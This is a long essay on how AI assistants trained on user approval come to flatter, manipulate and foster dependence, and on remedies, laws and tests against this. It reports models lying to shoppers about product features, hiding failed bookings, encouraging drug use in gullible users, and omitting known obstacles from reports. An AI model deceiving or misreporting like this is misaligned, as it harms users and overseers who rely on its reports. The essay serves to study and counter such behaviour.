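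A time limit is a crude protection against dependence. It would interrupt a programmer halfway through fixing a bug but do nothing for someone who has one short, harmful conversation every night. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, people who spent more time with AI each day didn't benefit more from the break, but those who had used ChatGPT for longer overall did. A hard limit could also cut off a person in crisis, so it would need an exception.

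Adjustable personalities let people choose how warm an assistant is. Joshi and colleagues suggest offering an option without the social and emotional layers, possibly as the default. As the default, it would help users who dislike flattery but never open the settings. It would do less for people who want to hear that they are right, because they can choose the friendly version. Developers could reduce this problem by letting the setting change only the tone. They would have to check that both versions give the same verdict on, for example, a business plan.

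Limiting an assistant's memory makes it harder for the model to tailor manipulation to a person. The models trained by Williams and colleagues did this using notes about their users. Turning memory off would be a problem for someone who wants the assistant to remember a nut allergy. A narrower rule could let the assistant store facts and preferences but not judgements about character, such as a note that the user trusts whatever a therapist says. The model could still infer such traits from the current conversation.

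### Making the assistant less convenient

Designers of social media and phone apps sometimes add friction, meaning deliberate effort or delay, to interrupt habitual use. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tested six ways of doing this with 24 people. Each participant wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words, one with each friction design, one with a conventional chatbot and one without AI. Afterwards they rated how strongly they felt that the writing was their own:

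| Version | What the participant had to accept | Sense of ownership (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional chatbot | Nothing unusual | 2.00 |
| Hold Reveal | Holding down four keys to see the reply | 3.00 |
| User Echo | Drafting an answer before seeing the chatbot's | 3.04 |
| Timer Lockout | Seeing the reply for only 15 seconds at a time | 3.21 |
| Less is More | One sentence per reply | 3.38 |
| Think Multiplier | Writing at least 20 words to get about half as many back | 3.92 |
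| Elenchus | Getting only questions in reply | 4.25 |
| No AI | Writing alone | 4.71 |

All six designs increased workload and writing time compared with the conventional chatbot. On these short tasks, they also took longer on average than writing without AI. Most of the designs improved memory. After an arithmetic distraction task, people recalled 38 per cent of what they had written with the conventional chatbot and 78 per cent with Elenchus. User Echo did not significantly improve memory, perhaps because people could still copy a finished answer after contributing their own idea.

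Some participants got around the restrictions. One met Think Multiplier's word requirement by adding strings of single letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies. A participant who already knew what to argue found Elenchus's questions frustrating. Chen and Gero conclude that people may benefit more from friction they can turn on when it suits the task, so it would mostly help those who already want it.

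The study offers little evidence about dependence, because Chen and Gero were trying to keep people involved in their writing, not to reduce their use of the assistant. People sent an average of 6.0 messages with Less is More, which gives one sentence at a time, and 2.1 with the conventional chatbot. This should worry anyone who tracks engagement, because a company that counted messages would see Less is More as a great success.

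### What the law covers

No law listed here sets limits on the reward used to train an assistant, though some could reach it indirectly:

| Law | Does it cover behaviour learned in training? | Does it cover the training objective? |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5 | Probably, if the behaviour deceives or seriously harms consumers | Not directly, but a settlement or order could |
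| EU Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Yes, but only on online platforms | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Yes, if it is reasonably likely to cause significant harm | No |
| EU Digital Fairness Act (planned) | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text |
| California's SB 243 | Only a few kinds, such as content about suicide | No |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Yes, in services built on continuing emotional interaction | Partly, since dependence may not be a goal |

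In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh that injury. Neither unfairness nor deception requires intent, so a behaviour that emerged in training could be illegal.

But the best-known cases concern fixed designs. In 2022, the games company Epic agreed to pay $245 million in refunds after the FTC alleged that confusing buttons in *Fortnite* led players to buy things by accident. The FTC could point to those buttons, but to show that a chatbot's flattery injured people, it would need many conversations and probably a comparison with a less flattering version.

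The FTC has occasionally intervened in how companies train models. In 2021, it required the photo app Everalbum to delete models built from users' photos, after alleging that the company had misled people about face recognition. The case concerned training data, not rewards, but it shows that a consumer protection order can cover the models behind a product as well as its interface.

In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they assess the safety of companion chatbots and how they make money from engagement. The second question is close to asking what the chatbots are trained to optimize. Nearly a year later, the inquiry had led to no rule, settlement or enforcement action, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*.

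Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users. The ban depends on what the interface does, so a learned behaviour could violate it. But it applies to online platforms, which publish material on behalf of their users, and a private conversation with an assistant isn't published. A companion app where people publish characters for others to talk to is more likely to be covered. The article's examples are fixed designs, such as repeated pop-ups and subscriptions that are harder to end than to start.

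The AI Act applies more clearly to assistants. Besides the ban on manipulative techniques discussed earlier, Article 5 bans AI systems from exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is reasonably likely. A model that harms gullible users wouldn't automatically fall under this ban, because gullibility isn't on the list. Fines for breaking Article 5 can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Fines that large could lead a company to change its training, although Article 5 doesn't regulate training objectives.

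The planned Digital Fairness Act could fill some of these gaps. The European Commission's 2025 consultation on the Act covered dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation. In a non-binding resolution that November, the European Parliament called for a ban on engagement-based recommendation algorithms for minors. A comparable rule for chatbots would restrict what they are trained to maximise, so regulators wouldn't have to identify each manipulative sentence.

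California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that users are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must also have a protocol to prevent their chatbots from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user every three hours to take a break and take steps against sexually explicit material. People injured by a violation can sue.

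The law doesn't prohibit chatbots from flattering users or making them feel guilty for leaving. An earlier draft would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more engagement, but legislators removed that provision. Just Security reports that laws in Oregon and Washington, which take effect on 1 January 2027, address manipulative tactics such as messages that simulate abandonment, but only for minors. A company could comply by removing those messages and still reward long conversations in training.

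The Chinese rules that took effect on 15 July 2026 come closest to addressing the objective. They cover services that imitate a person's character and provide continuing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they exclude work assistants, customer service and question-answering tools that don't involve such interaction, and probably don't apply to providers abroad.

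The rules combine old and new remedies, as shown in City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Article 8 prohibits catering to users so excessively that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer. Article 10 bars companies from making dependence, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service. Article 18 requires a reminder after every two hours of continuous use for all users, whether or not they show signs of dependence. Article 19 requires the service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave and prohibits it from continuing the conversation to keep them there.

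Article 19 specifies an effect, so it covers both guilt and teasers. Article 10 is harder to apply. A company that rewards seven-day return visits can truthfully say that its goal is a useful product, even if training makes some people dependent. The required safety assessments might reveal the problem because they cover training data and how long people use the service. But Just Security notes that they don't include emotional dependence as a separate category.

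Companies may also withdraw features instead of changing how they train their models. Doubao and Qwen, China's two largest consumer AI apps, shut down user-made personas around the date the rules took effect but did not change their general assistants. Some people lost companions modelled on dead relatives. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to another of its apps, which specialises in such characters. It is also hard to keep companions separate from general assistants, since a user can come to confide in a writing assistant that nobody marketed as a companion.

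The maximum fine under the rules is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), and it applies only if the violation endangered someone's life or health and had harmful consequences. For a large company, suspension of the service is a much stronger deterrent.

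## Changing what the model is rewarded for

Developers can change what a model is rewarded for without waiting for a law. This remedy isn't available for fixed interfaces, such as ordinary web pages, because they don't learn from their results. Most of the evidence on changing rewards comes from simulations, and each change has a drawback, such as losing information about users or the ability to adapt to them.

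### Giving ratings less weight

The simplest change is to give user feedback less weight. OpenAI says it considers whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, in line with its written rules and liked by users, so it could reduce the weight on what users like without new research. Meta's experiment with hearts suggests this would make the model somewhat more helpful, since helpfulness fell as the weight on hearts rose.

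Lowering the weight on user feedback works better when another reward scores the same conversations. In the invented example of the business plan, a weight of 0.2 on user feedback left only 0.2 per cent of answers flattering, because trained raters marked flattery down. If the raters never see business plans, user feedback is the only reward for those answers. At the same weight, a flattering answer then gets 0.08 more reward than a candid one. With β still at 0.1, the share of flattering answers rises from 10 to 20 per cent, so the lower weight slows the increase but doesn't reverse it.

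Ignoring user feedback would waste information that raters can't supply, such as whether a program crashed on the user's computer. A developer can keep this information by sending conversations that get a thumbs-down to a reviewer, who decides whether the answer was wrong, rude or merely unwelcome, and writes a better one if necessary. The thumbs-down itself never enters the reward. If a user objected to hearing that their plan would lose money, for example, the reviewer can mark the answer as good.

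Reviewing conversations takes staff time, and people who confide in an assistant may not want a stranger to read what they wrote. A reviewer who reads 200 conversations a day would cover 0.02 per cent of a million daily complaints, so the company would have to review a small sample and would miss rare problems.

A more serious weakness is that people complain only about what they notice. The couple with the false restaurant booking will have no reason to complain until the evening of their dinner, and someone who enjoys undeserved praise may never complain. Reviewers therefore also need a random sample of conversations, including some with a thumbs-up.

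### Asking again later

Suppose someone asks an assistant about a used car. Answer A is enthusiastic, and the user rates it 0.9 at once but 0.3 a month later, after the first repair bill. Answer B recommends an inspection and gets 0.6 at once and 0.7 a month later. If w is the weight on the later rating, then:

reward for A = 0.9(1 − w) + 0.3w = 0.9 − 0.6w

reward for B = 0.6(1 − w) + 0.7w = 0.6 + 0.1w

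B wins when 0.7w is greater than 0.3, which means that the later rating needs more than about 43 per cent of the weight.

A small follow-up survey won't achieve this by itself. If one user in ten replies and the developer pools all the ratings, the later ones make up 9 per cent of the total and A wins easily. For A to lose, each later rating would have to count more than 7.5 times as much as an immediate one. Those who reply may also be unrepresentative, since people who felt cheated may have deleted the app by then.

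In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was working on better ways to measure whether ChatGPT helps people in the long run, as well as whether they like an answer at the time, but it didn't explain how.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the wait with reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which shows evaluators a plausible simulated outcome before asking for their feedback. In the main experiment, a language model plays a shopper who asks a chatbot about three products. The chatbot can see all their features and prices, but the shopper has to ask about them. The shopper decides what to buy, if anything, and then compares two such conversations. In the ordinary version it compares them immediately, but in the hindsight version it first learns whether the product meets its requirement.

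A simple case shows why this discourages lying. The shopper needs an 8K television, and none of the three is 8K. A suitable purchase scores 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the chatbot lies and the shopper becomes 90 per cent sure that a set is 8K, buying it seems to be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An honest answer leads to no purchase and scores 0. The lie therefore scores 0.8 more than the honest answer if the shopper judges before delivery, but 1 less if the shopper judges afterwards, because it raised the shopper's expectations without changing the television.

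Liang and colleagues argue that this protection holds even if the simulator is inaccurate, as long as the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the user.

Training small Llama models on immediate feedback raised simulated shoppers' satisfaction but pushed the actual benefit to them below zero. One model falsely told a shopper that two of the products had 8K resolution. Training on feedback given with hindsight raised both satisfaction and benefit.

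The researchers then tested two of the trained models on 200 people. Each participant received a shopping requirement, questioned one of the models by choosing from set questions with ready-made replies, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service, and buyers then learned whether the product was suitable. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it, which gave the regret rate:

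| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Actual benefit accounts for price, so a suitable product that cost twice as much as the cheapest suitable one counts as 0.5. A company that looked only at the first rating would think the models were equally good. Hindsight training also made the first rating more informative, as it correlated with actual benefit for the model trained with hindsight but not for the other one.

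The result is convincing for shopping, where a product either has the required feature or doesn't. Personal advice is harder to judge. If two sisters had quarreled, the simulator would have to predict from one sister's account how the other would take an apology. Its errors would reward advice whose results it overestimates, though they wouldn't reward lying. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of events will need more elaborate simulations.

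People who bought nothing also received no further information in the human study. A chatbot that talks users out of a purchase or booking could therefore go uncorrected, as the filtered model did when it discouraged a user from going to the ballet. The simulator would also have to show people what they missed.

### Scoring accuracy and the user's interest separately

A developer can also score accuracy and the user's interest directly, instead of inferring them from approval. A computer can easily check some outcomes. In the booking experiment, it could compare the chatbot's answer with the booking tool's log and give a low score to any claim of success that followed an error, however pleased the user was. For medical or emotional questions, experts can write a rubric listing what a good answer should include and avoid, and a person or a model can score answers against it.

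Which answer earns the higher reward depends on how the developer combines the scores. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.4 and 0.9. With equal weights, the candid answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65. If approval gets 60 per cent of the weight, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.66. A developer can prevent this by counting approval only for answers that score at least 0.7 for accuracy, so that approval can't make up for an inaccurate answer. Among the answers that pass, however, approval still favours the most flattering.

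GPT-5 is the best evidence that a separate score can work in a commercial product. OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, and measured sycophancy fell by more than half, although GPT-5 also differed from the earlier model in many other ways. A general score for good behaviour may not be enough. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that favoured helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it chose disempowering answers about as often as random selection would.

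But expert judgement is expensive. OpenAI worked with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries on rubrics for evaluating long conversations, but it didn't say whether it also uses them as a reward. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*, clinicians also helped define unhealthy attachment, and OpenAI trained ChatGPT to discourage people from treating it as their main source of emotional support.

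A model can also learn to satisfy a rubric without helping anyone. If mentioning professional help earns a point, the model may recommend a therapist to someone who has had a dull day at work. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of how its models should behave, gives a similar example. A model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this isn't in the person's interest, might learn more generally to put protecting itself from blame ahead of the person's needs.

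### Keeping personal traits out of the approval score

Williams and colleagues trained models that learned to harm gullible users because those users' ratings rewarded it. A developer could instead reward each answer according to how users in general would rate it, by training the reward model on many people's ratings after removing notes about their character and past conversations. The same answer to the same message would then earn the same reward, whoever sent the message.

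Going by the ratings in that experiment, with 2 per cent of users exploitable, a harmful answer to a gullible user would earn about 1.6 under a pooled reward instead of 8.6, and training would discourage it. Researchers could check this by repeating the 2 per cent experiment with a pooled reward.

This protects a minority only from answers that most people dislike. If most users enjoy flattery, flattery also gets a high pooled score. The user's message may also reveal the information that the developer removed from the notes. For example, the reward model can learn that people who write things like "you're the only one I trust" enjoy indulgent answers.

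Pooling also makes the assistant less personal. A nurse and a worried parent who ask the same question about a fever want different answers, and a pooled score rewards a compromise between them. The developer could let the reward depend on preferences that users set, such as reading level or length. The assistant would still adapt less well to people who never open the settings.

Hiding personal information from the model as well would go too far. A note that someone has survived an overdose makes it easier to exploit them, but it also gives the model a reason to be careful. The model and the safety score can use such a note as long as the approval score doesn't.

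OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, includes an example that shows a drawback of limiting targeted persuasion. A 41-year-old father of two daughters explains which candidate he favours and asks the model to change his view. The recommended answer gives him relevant information and general arguments for the other candidate but doesn't tailor the persuasion to him, so he gets a weaker challenge than he asked for. If it did, anyone could get round the rule by posing as the person they wanted to manipulate. The rule covers only political persuasion, and it governs the model's answers rather than its reward.

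### Penalising influence on the user

A system rewarded over a long period can get more reward by changing the people who supply it. Researchers first studied this in recommender systems, which choose videos or posts for people. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, so a recommender can raise engagement by shifting users towards the easier ones.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose predicting such shifts before release and training against them. They first train a model on records of what users saw and chose. It infers users' preferences and predicts how these would change under a different recommender. They then add two terms to the reward:

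reward = value by current preferences + value by initial preferences + value by "natural" preferences

All three terms score the same items. Natural preferences are those the user would have developed if the recommender had picked items at random. An item earns a high total only if the user would also have valued it without the system's influence. In the experiment, the three terms had equal weight:

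| Value of the recommended items | Ordinary training | With the two added terms |
|---|---|---|
| By current preferences (engagement) | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By natural preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Under ordinary training, users ended up engaging with items that had no value under their initial preferences. The added terms largely prevented this, but engagement fell by 30 per cent. The total rose from 6.33 to 16.05, though some increase was to be expected because the second recommender was trained to raise that total. In another run, the researchers trained the recommender on their learned model of users instead of the simulated users themselves, and the total still reached 15.52. The method therefore still worked despite some errors in the user model.

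Carroll and colleagues simulated all the users and deliberately designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded. Their method also assumes that the developer knows roughly how preferences lead to choices.

Choosing a baseline is harder for an assistant than for a video recommender, because a random answer to a question is useless, while a randomly chosen video can still be watched. The developer could compare the assistant with a terse, neutral one or with no assistant at all, but either choice requires judging which influences are normal. The penalty can also apply to welcome changes, such as when a student who hated statistics comes to enjoy it. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless systems, and they don't want a recommender that tries to keep people's preferences fixed.

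*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes removing the reward that a system can gain by changing the user, rather than penalising the changes themselves. It calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state that part should be in and easy to harm it on purpose, as with a person's political beliefs. Training calculates the reward as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have under some default action.

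In Farquhar and colleagues' simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and an ordinary agent pushes them into the river. Farquhar and colleagues treat the person's position as delicate and calculate the reward as if the person were still on the path. Pushing then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path, because it still responds to changes it had no incentive to cause.

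For an assistant, the delicate part could be the user's trust. Suppose one flattering answer makes a user more trusting, and the user then rates each of the next ten answers 0.1 higher. Ordinary long-term training credits the flattery with an extra 1.0. A path-specific objective calculates the later ratings as if trust had followed its default course, which removes the extra credit. This objective also handles the case of the student who comes to enjoy statistics, because the assistant gets neither a penalty nor a bonus for that change.

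But the user still gives the flattering answer itself a thumbs-up. The developer could treat the user's mood as delicate too, but a rating that excludes the effect of mood would be hard to calculate and might contain little information.

The method also needs a simulation of how trust would otherwise have developed, because experiments alone can't identify these effects over several steps. It is safe only if influence that the system has no incentive to exert is harmless, a condition Farquhar and colleagues call stability. It failed in their test with a simulated recommender, where users became more interested in whatever they saw. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but some drift occurred even with random recommendations. People might similarly come to depend on an assistant just because it is convenient.

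Neither method has been tried on an assistant in these studies, so I would treat both as research proposals rather than remedies a company could adopt right away.

### Training towards a written standard

A company can also write down how its assistant should behave and reward answers that comply. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish such documents and use them in training.

OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it intends to optimise responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The Model Spec also makes truthfulness a default that users can change only by asking explicitly. A model therefore breaks the rules if it starts flattering someone because they seem to enjoy it, but may not if they asked for flattery.

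Askell and colleagues go into more detail about reliance in Anthropic's document. They write that Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, and should not flatter people or foster excessive engagement or reliance when this isn't in their genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve their skills. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

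An auditor with access inside OpenAI could check the company's commitment by seeing whether time spent enters the reward, but outsiders can't check it by reading answers. OpenAI also gets to decide which use counts as "non-beneficial". Anthropic's standard applies to behaviour that users can see, but someone still has to judge what a person would endorse.

Evidence that models follow these standards is limited. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released its flattering update in April 2025. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully comply, partly because training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the rules. In March 2026 it published tests that cover as many of the rules as possible with a small number of examples. Compliance has improved from one model to the next, though OpenAI attributes a small part of the improvement to testing older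 models against newer rules. With so few examples per rule, the tests offer little evidence about compliance with any single rule, such as the one against flattery.

*SpecEval* (2025) tests whether models follow their own developer's published standard. In its main analysis, each model judges its own answers, so the developer can't easily attribute a failure to an outsider misreading the standard. But if training has led a model to classify flattery as kindness, it may pass its own flattering answers.

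Anthropic uses sycophancy as one measure of whether Claude behaves as intended, and Askell and colleagues concede that its behaviour may not always match the document. The large study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues can't show whether Claude's behaviour matches this version of the document, because its data come from before Anthropic published it in January 2026.

### Whether overriding ratings is paternalistic

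All these remedies give less weight to what users say they like at the time. Some people will object that adults can decide for themselves what a good answer is, and that a technology company is poorly placed to correct them. The users who protested when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o could reasonably have made this objection.

Both companies take this concern seriously. OpenAI makes as many of its rules as possible easy to override to avoid being paternalistic, and Askell and colleagues regard moralising as disrespectful. OpenAI also argues that if its models obeyed only the instructions that OpenAI considered good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions for everyone.

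However, a developer can give thumbs-up ratings less weight in training without stopping anyone from asking for encouragement. Someone who asks for it is making a choice about their own conversation, which the assistant can respect. A thumbs-up is a reaction to one answer, and training uses that reaction to change the answers other people get.

The developer can also train on the ratings users give later, when they know more, so it doesn't have to replace their judgement with its own. In the shopping study, people who had used the model trained on immediate feedback lowered their average rating from 3.74 to 2.65 once buyers knew what they had bought.

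This standard will sometimes favour behaviour that the developer dislikes. If people who have used a warm companion for a year understand how it works and still want it, their later judgement counts in its favour. Some participants interviewed by Shi and colleagues preferred a flattering answer even after recognising the flattery. I think a developer that appeals to users' considered judgement has to accept such results, at least where nobody else gets hurt.

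A user's later judgement is less reliable when the assistant has helped to shape it. If the assistant convinces someone that their sister was to blame for a quarrel, they may still approve of the advice a year later. In such cases, the developer can ask people what they want before the conversation starts. Someone who chose "tell me when I'm being unfair" on a calm day has given the assistant permission to disagree with them during a quarrel, even if they give the reply a thumbs-down.

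## Testing for manipulative behaviour before and after release

A developer that changes the reward still has to check whether the new model manipulates people less than the old one. Product teams normally compare two versions with an A/B test, but that doesn't work here if manipulation raises the metrics being compared.

### Why the worse model can win

In early 2025, OpenAI's A/B tests compared models on thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use. Flattery can improve all of these. After the April update, OpenAI conceded that the tests lacked the signals to reveal the model's sycophancy. Testing on more people would only have made the team more certain that users liked the flattering version.

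Williams and colleagues evaluated the version with the highest simulated ratings from each training run, since a company would choose that one in practice. Those versions encouraged drug use and told users that failed bookings had succeeded.

A/B tests are still useful if the team changes what it measures. Because users are assigned to versions at random, the team can see a version's effect on anything it measures, including users' regret. For instance, the team could count the messages people send after saying goodbye and treat an increase as a fault.

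A developer can also check whether a metric favours flattery by reviewing its old A/B tests. Suppose it scores both versions in each of 40 tests for flattery. If flattery made no difference to retention, the more flattering version would have won about 20 times. If it won 28 times, the probability of 28 or more wins by chance is under 1 per cent. The flattering versions might have won for a related reason, such as livelier writing, but the developer would know not to rely on retention alone when choosing the next model.

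### DarkBench and newer benchmarks

Another approach is to score answers against a written description of the bad behaviour, so that answers get no credit for pleasing the user. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did this for six behaviours in *DarkBench*. They wrote prompts likely to provoke each behaviour and had language models write more in the same style, for a total of 660. Fourteen models answered every prompt once. Three judge models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) then decided whether each answer showed the behaviour.

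| Category | What the judges looked for | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing a text's meaning while summarising or rephrasing it | 79% |
| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what a chatbot is | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful content | 55% |
| Anthropomorphisation | Presenting itself as a person | 35% |
| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% |
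| Sycophancy | Shading the truth to reinforce the user's views | 13% |

The overall average was 48 per cent, with individual models ranging from 30 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. The researchers chose the prompts to provoke bad answers, so these are not rates for everyday use. The average also includes sneaking and harmful generation, which don't obviously benefit the company. Without them, it falls to 39 per cent.

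A model's overall score can also mislead someone choosing between models. Claude 3 Opus had one of the lowest overall scores, at 33 per cent, but it scored 84 per cent on user retention, the behaviour most closely tied to engagement. GPT-4 scored 65 per cent on user retention.

Kran and colleagues used three models as judges in case one favoured related models. They found a possible example of this in Gemini 1.5 Pro, which rated brand bias in Gemini models more leniently than the other judges did. All the models they tested are long out of date, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

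Building Humane Technology, a group of developers and researchers, released HumaneBench in November 2025. The benchmark has 800 scenarios, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals to lose weight. *A new AI benchmark tests whether chatbots protect human wellbeing* (Bellan, 2025) describes three test conditions: default settings, instructions to put the user's wellbeing first, and instructions to disregard it. People and three language models scored the answers. When instructed to disregard wellbeing, 71 per cent of the 14 models became actively harmful. Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being* puts the number of models at 15, four of which kept their safeguards.

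That result concerns obedience to bad instructions. The default condition is more relevant to what models have learned. In that condition, nearly all of them encouraged further interaction when users had been chatting for hours or were using AI to avoid real-world tasks. Yet *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?* (Rumage, 2025) reports that most of the chatbots behaved safely by default. Both can be true because respect for the user's attention is only one of the benchmark's eight principles, and a model can do well on the others.

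Tests of single answers also miss behaviour that develops over a conversation. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes tests in which a simulated user with a hidden aim talks to a model for several turns. In one conversation, the model began with a balanced framework for deciding about a job offer, but when the user pressed for an answer, it told them to turn the offer down. In another, a model began by asking a student for ideas and ended up supplying the whole essay.

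ImpactBench covers ten models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. A judge model checks for 460 desirable and 349 undesirable behaviours. The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7 per cent of cases and avoided the undesirable ones in 53.1 per cent. In emotional conversations, they avoided soliciting continued engagement 1.7 per cent of the time.

Each model is tested in 60 conversations, six per behaviour, so 1.7 per cent probably means one conversation. Even with so few conversations, the true rate is unlikely to be above 9 per cent. A greater weakness is the pressure from the simulated users, which experts rated as significant or extreme in 71 per cent of the sampled conversations. The judge may also have counted ordinary offers of further help as manipulative.

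Comparisons between teenagers and adults are less reliable. Models were 20 percentage points less likely with teenagers than with adults to give emotional support without signs of encouraging dependence. With 30 conversations per age group, that is a difference of six conversations, which could easily be due to chance when there are 809 behaviours to pick from.

Clinicians can write harder test cases than those in a general benchmark. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports on tests by the company Mpathic, in which 50 clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. Models generally responded adequately to explicit suicide risk. They did worse in separate tests on eating disorders, where users presented the problem as discipline or fitness. A model trained on user approval might do especially badly here, because users who describe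 disordered eating as discipline want praise for it.

### What developers' own tests cover

Developers publish some of their results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test for emotional reliance, in which a grading model checks whether answers break the company's rules on unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes mental health conversations with simulated users who try to draw out bad answers. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which OpenAI published a month later, also has a benchmark called MentalHealthBench.

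OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the system card, relays OpenAI's finding that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. The models that Williams and colleagues trained on approval similarly hid failed bookings. OpenAI's finding doesn't show that user feedback caused the omissions, because training on tasks graded by a computer can also reward a report that sounds complete.

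Anthropic compares each model with earlier ones. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's mental health results as comparable to those of Opus 5. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported mixed results compared with Mythos 5 on its standard safety tests, which include user wellbeing.

Comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide a slow decline. If a model fails 2 per cent of wellbeing tests and the developer accepts each new version that is up to half a percentage point worse, the failure rate can reach 5 per cent after six releases. A fixed upper limit on the failure rate would prevent this. The developer would have to keep the test conversations secret and add new ones, or later models might do well only because their training data included the test.

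### How many conversations someone has to read

A developer also needs to look at real conversations, and 200 chosen at random may sound like plenty. But suppose a model targets a small share of users and 80 per cent of its conversations with them are harmful. If everyone talks to it equally often, the harmful share of all conversations is:

h = 0.8 × share of users targeted

The chance that n random conversations include no harmful one is (1 − h)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the number needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one:

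n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − h), or roughly 3/h

| Users targeted | Harmful share of conversations | Chance that 200 include none | Number needed for a 95% chance of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6% | 4% | 190 |
| 0.15% | 0.12% | 79% | 2,500 |
| 0.07% | 0.056% | 89% | 5,300 |

The last two shares match OpenAI's estimates of the share of weekly users who show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT and the share who show signs of psychosis or mania. A team that reads 200 conversations has a good chance of detecting exploitation if the model exploits 2 per cent of users, but will probably miss it if the model exploits only the most attached users.

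Reviewers may also fail to recognise the harm. If they miss half the harmful conversations, they need to read about 5,000 in the middle case instead of 2,500. Finding one harmful conversation also doesn't show that the new model is worse than the old one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the rate, from 0.12 to 0.24 per cent, the team would need nearly 20,000 conversations from each version. People can't read that many, so a judge model would have to review most of them.

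A team can read considerably fewer conversations if it chooses where to look. If a program selects 5 per cent of users, including all of the targeted 0.15 per cent, then 3 per cent of the selected group are targets, and reading about 125 of the group's conversations gives a 95 per cent chance of finding a harmful one. If the program catches only half of the targets, the team must read about 250. But the program will find only the kind of vulnerability its developer had in mind, so the team should keep a random sample as well.

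### Changing only how vulnerable the user seems

Before release, testers can create made-up vulnerable users instead of searching for real ones. If a model behaves harmfully in 80 per cent of conversations with gullible people, the chance that ten conversations with a made-up gullible person all show no harmful behaviour is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

Testers can use the method behind Williams and colleagues' two versions of the restaurant owner Mateo. A tester takes a conversation of the kind used in training and makes two copies that differ in one respect, such as whether a note says the user is lonely. The model answers each copy many times, and a judge rates the replies without knowing which copy they came from.

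The replies may differ for a good reason, since a vulnerable user may need a more careful answer. The judge therefore has to decide whether the vulnerable user got worse advice. In cases like the failed bookings, the judge also needs to see what the booking tool reported.

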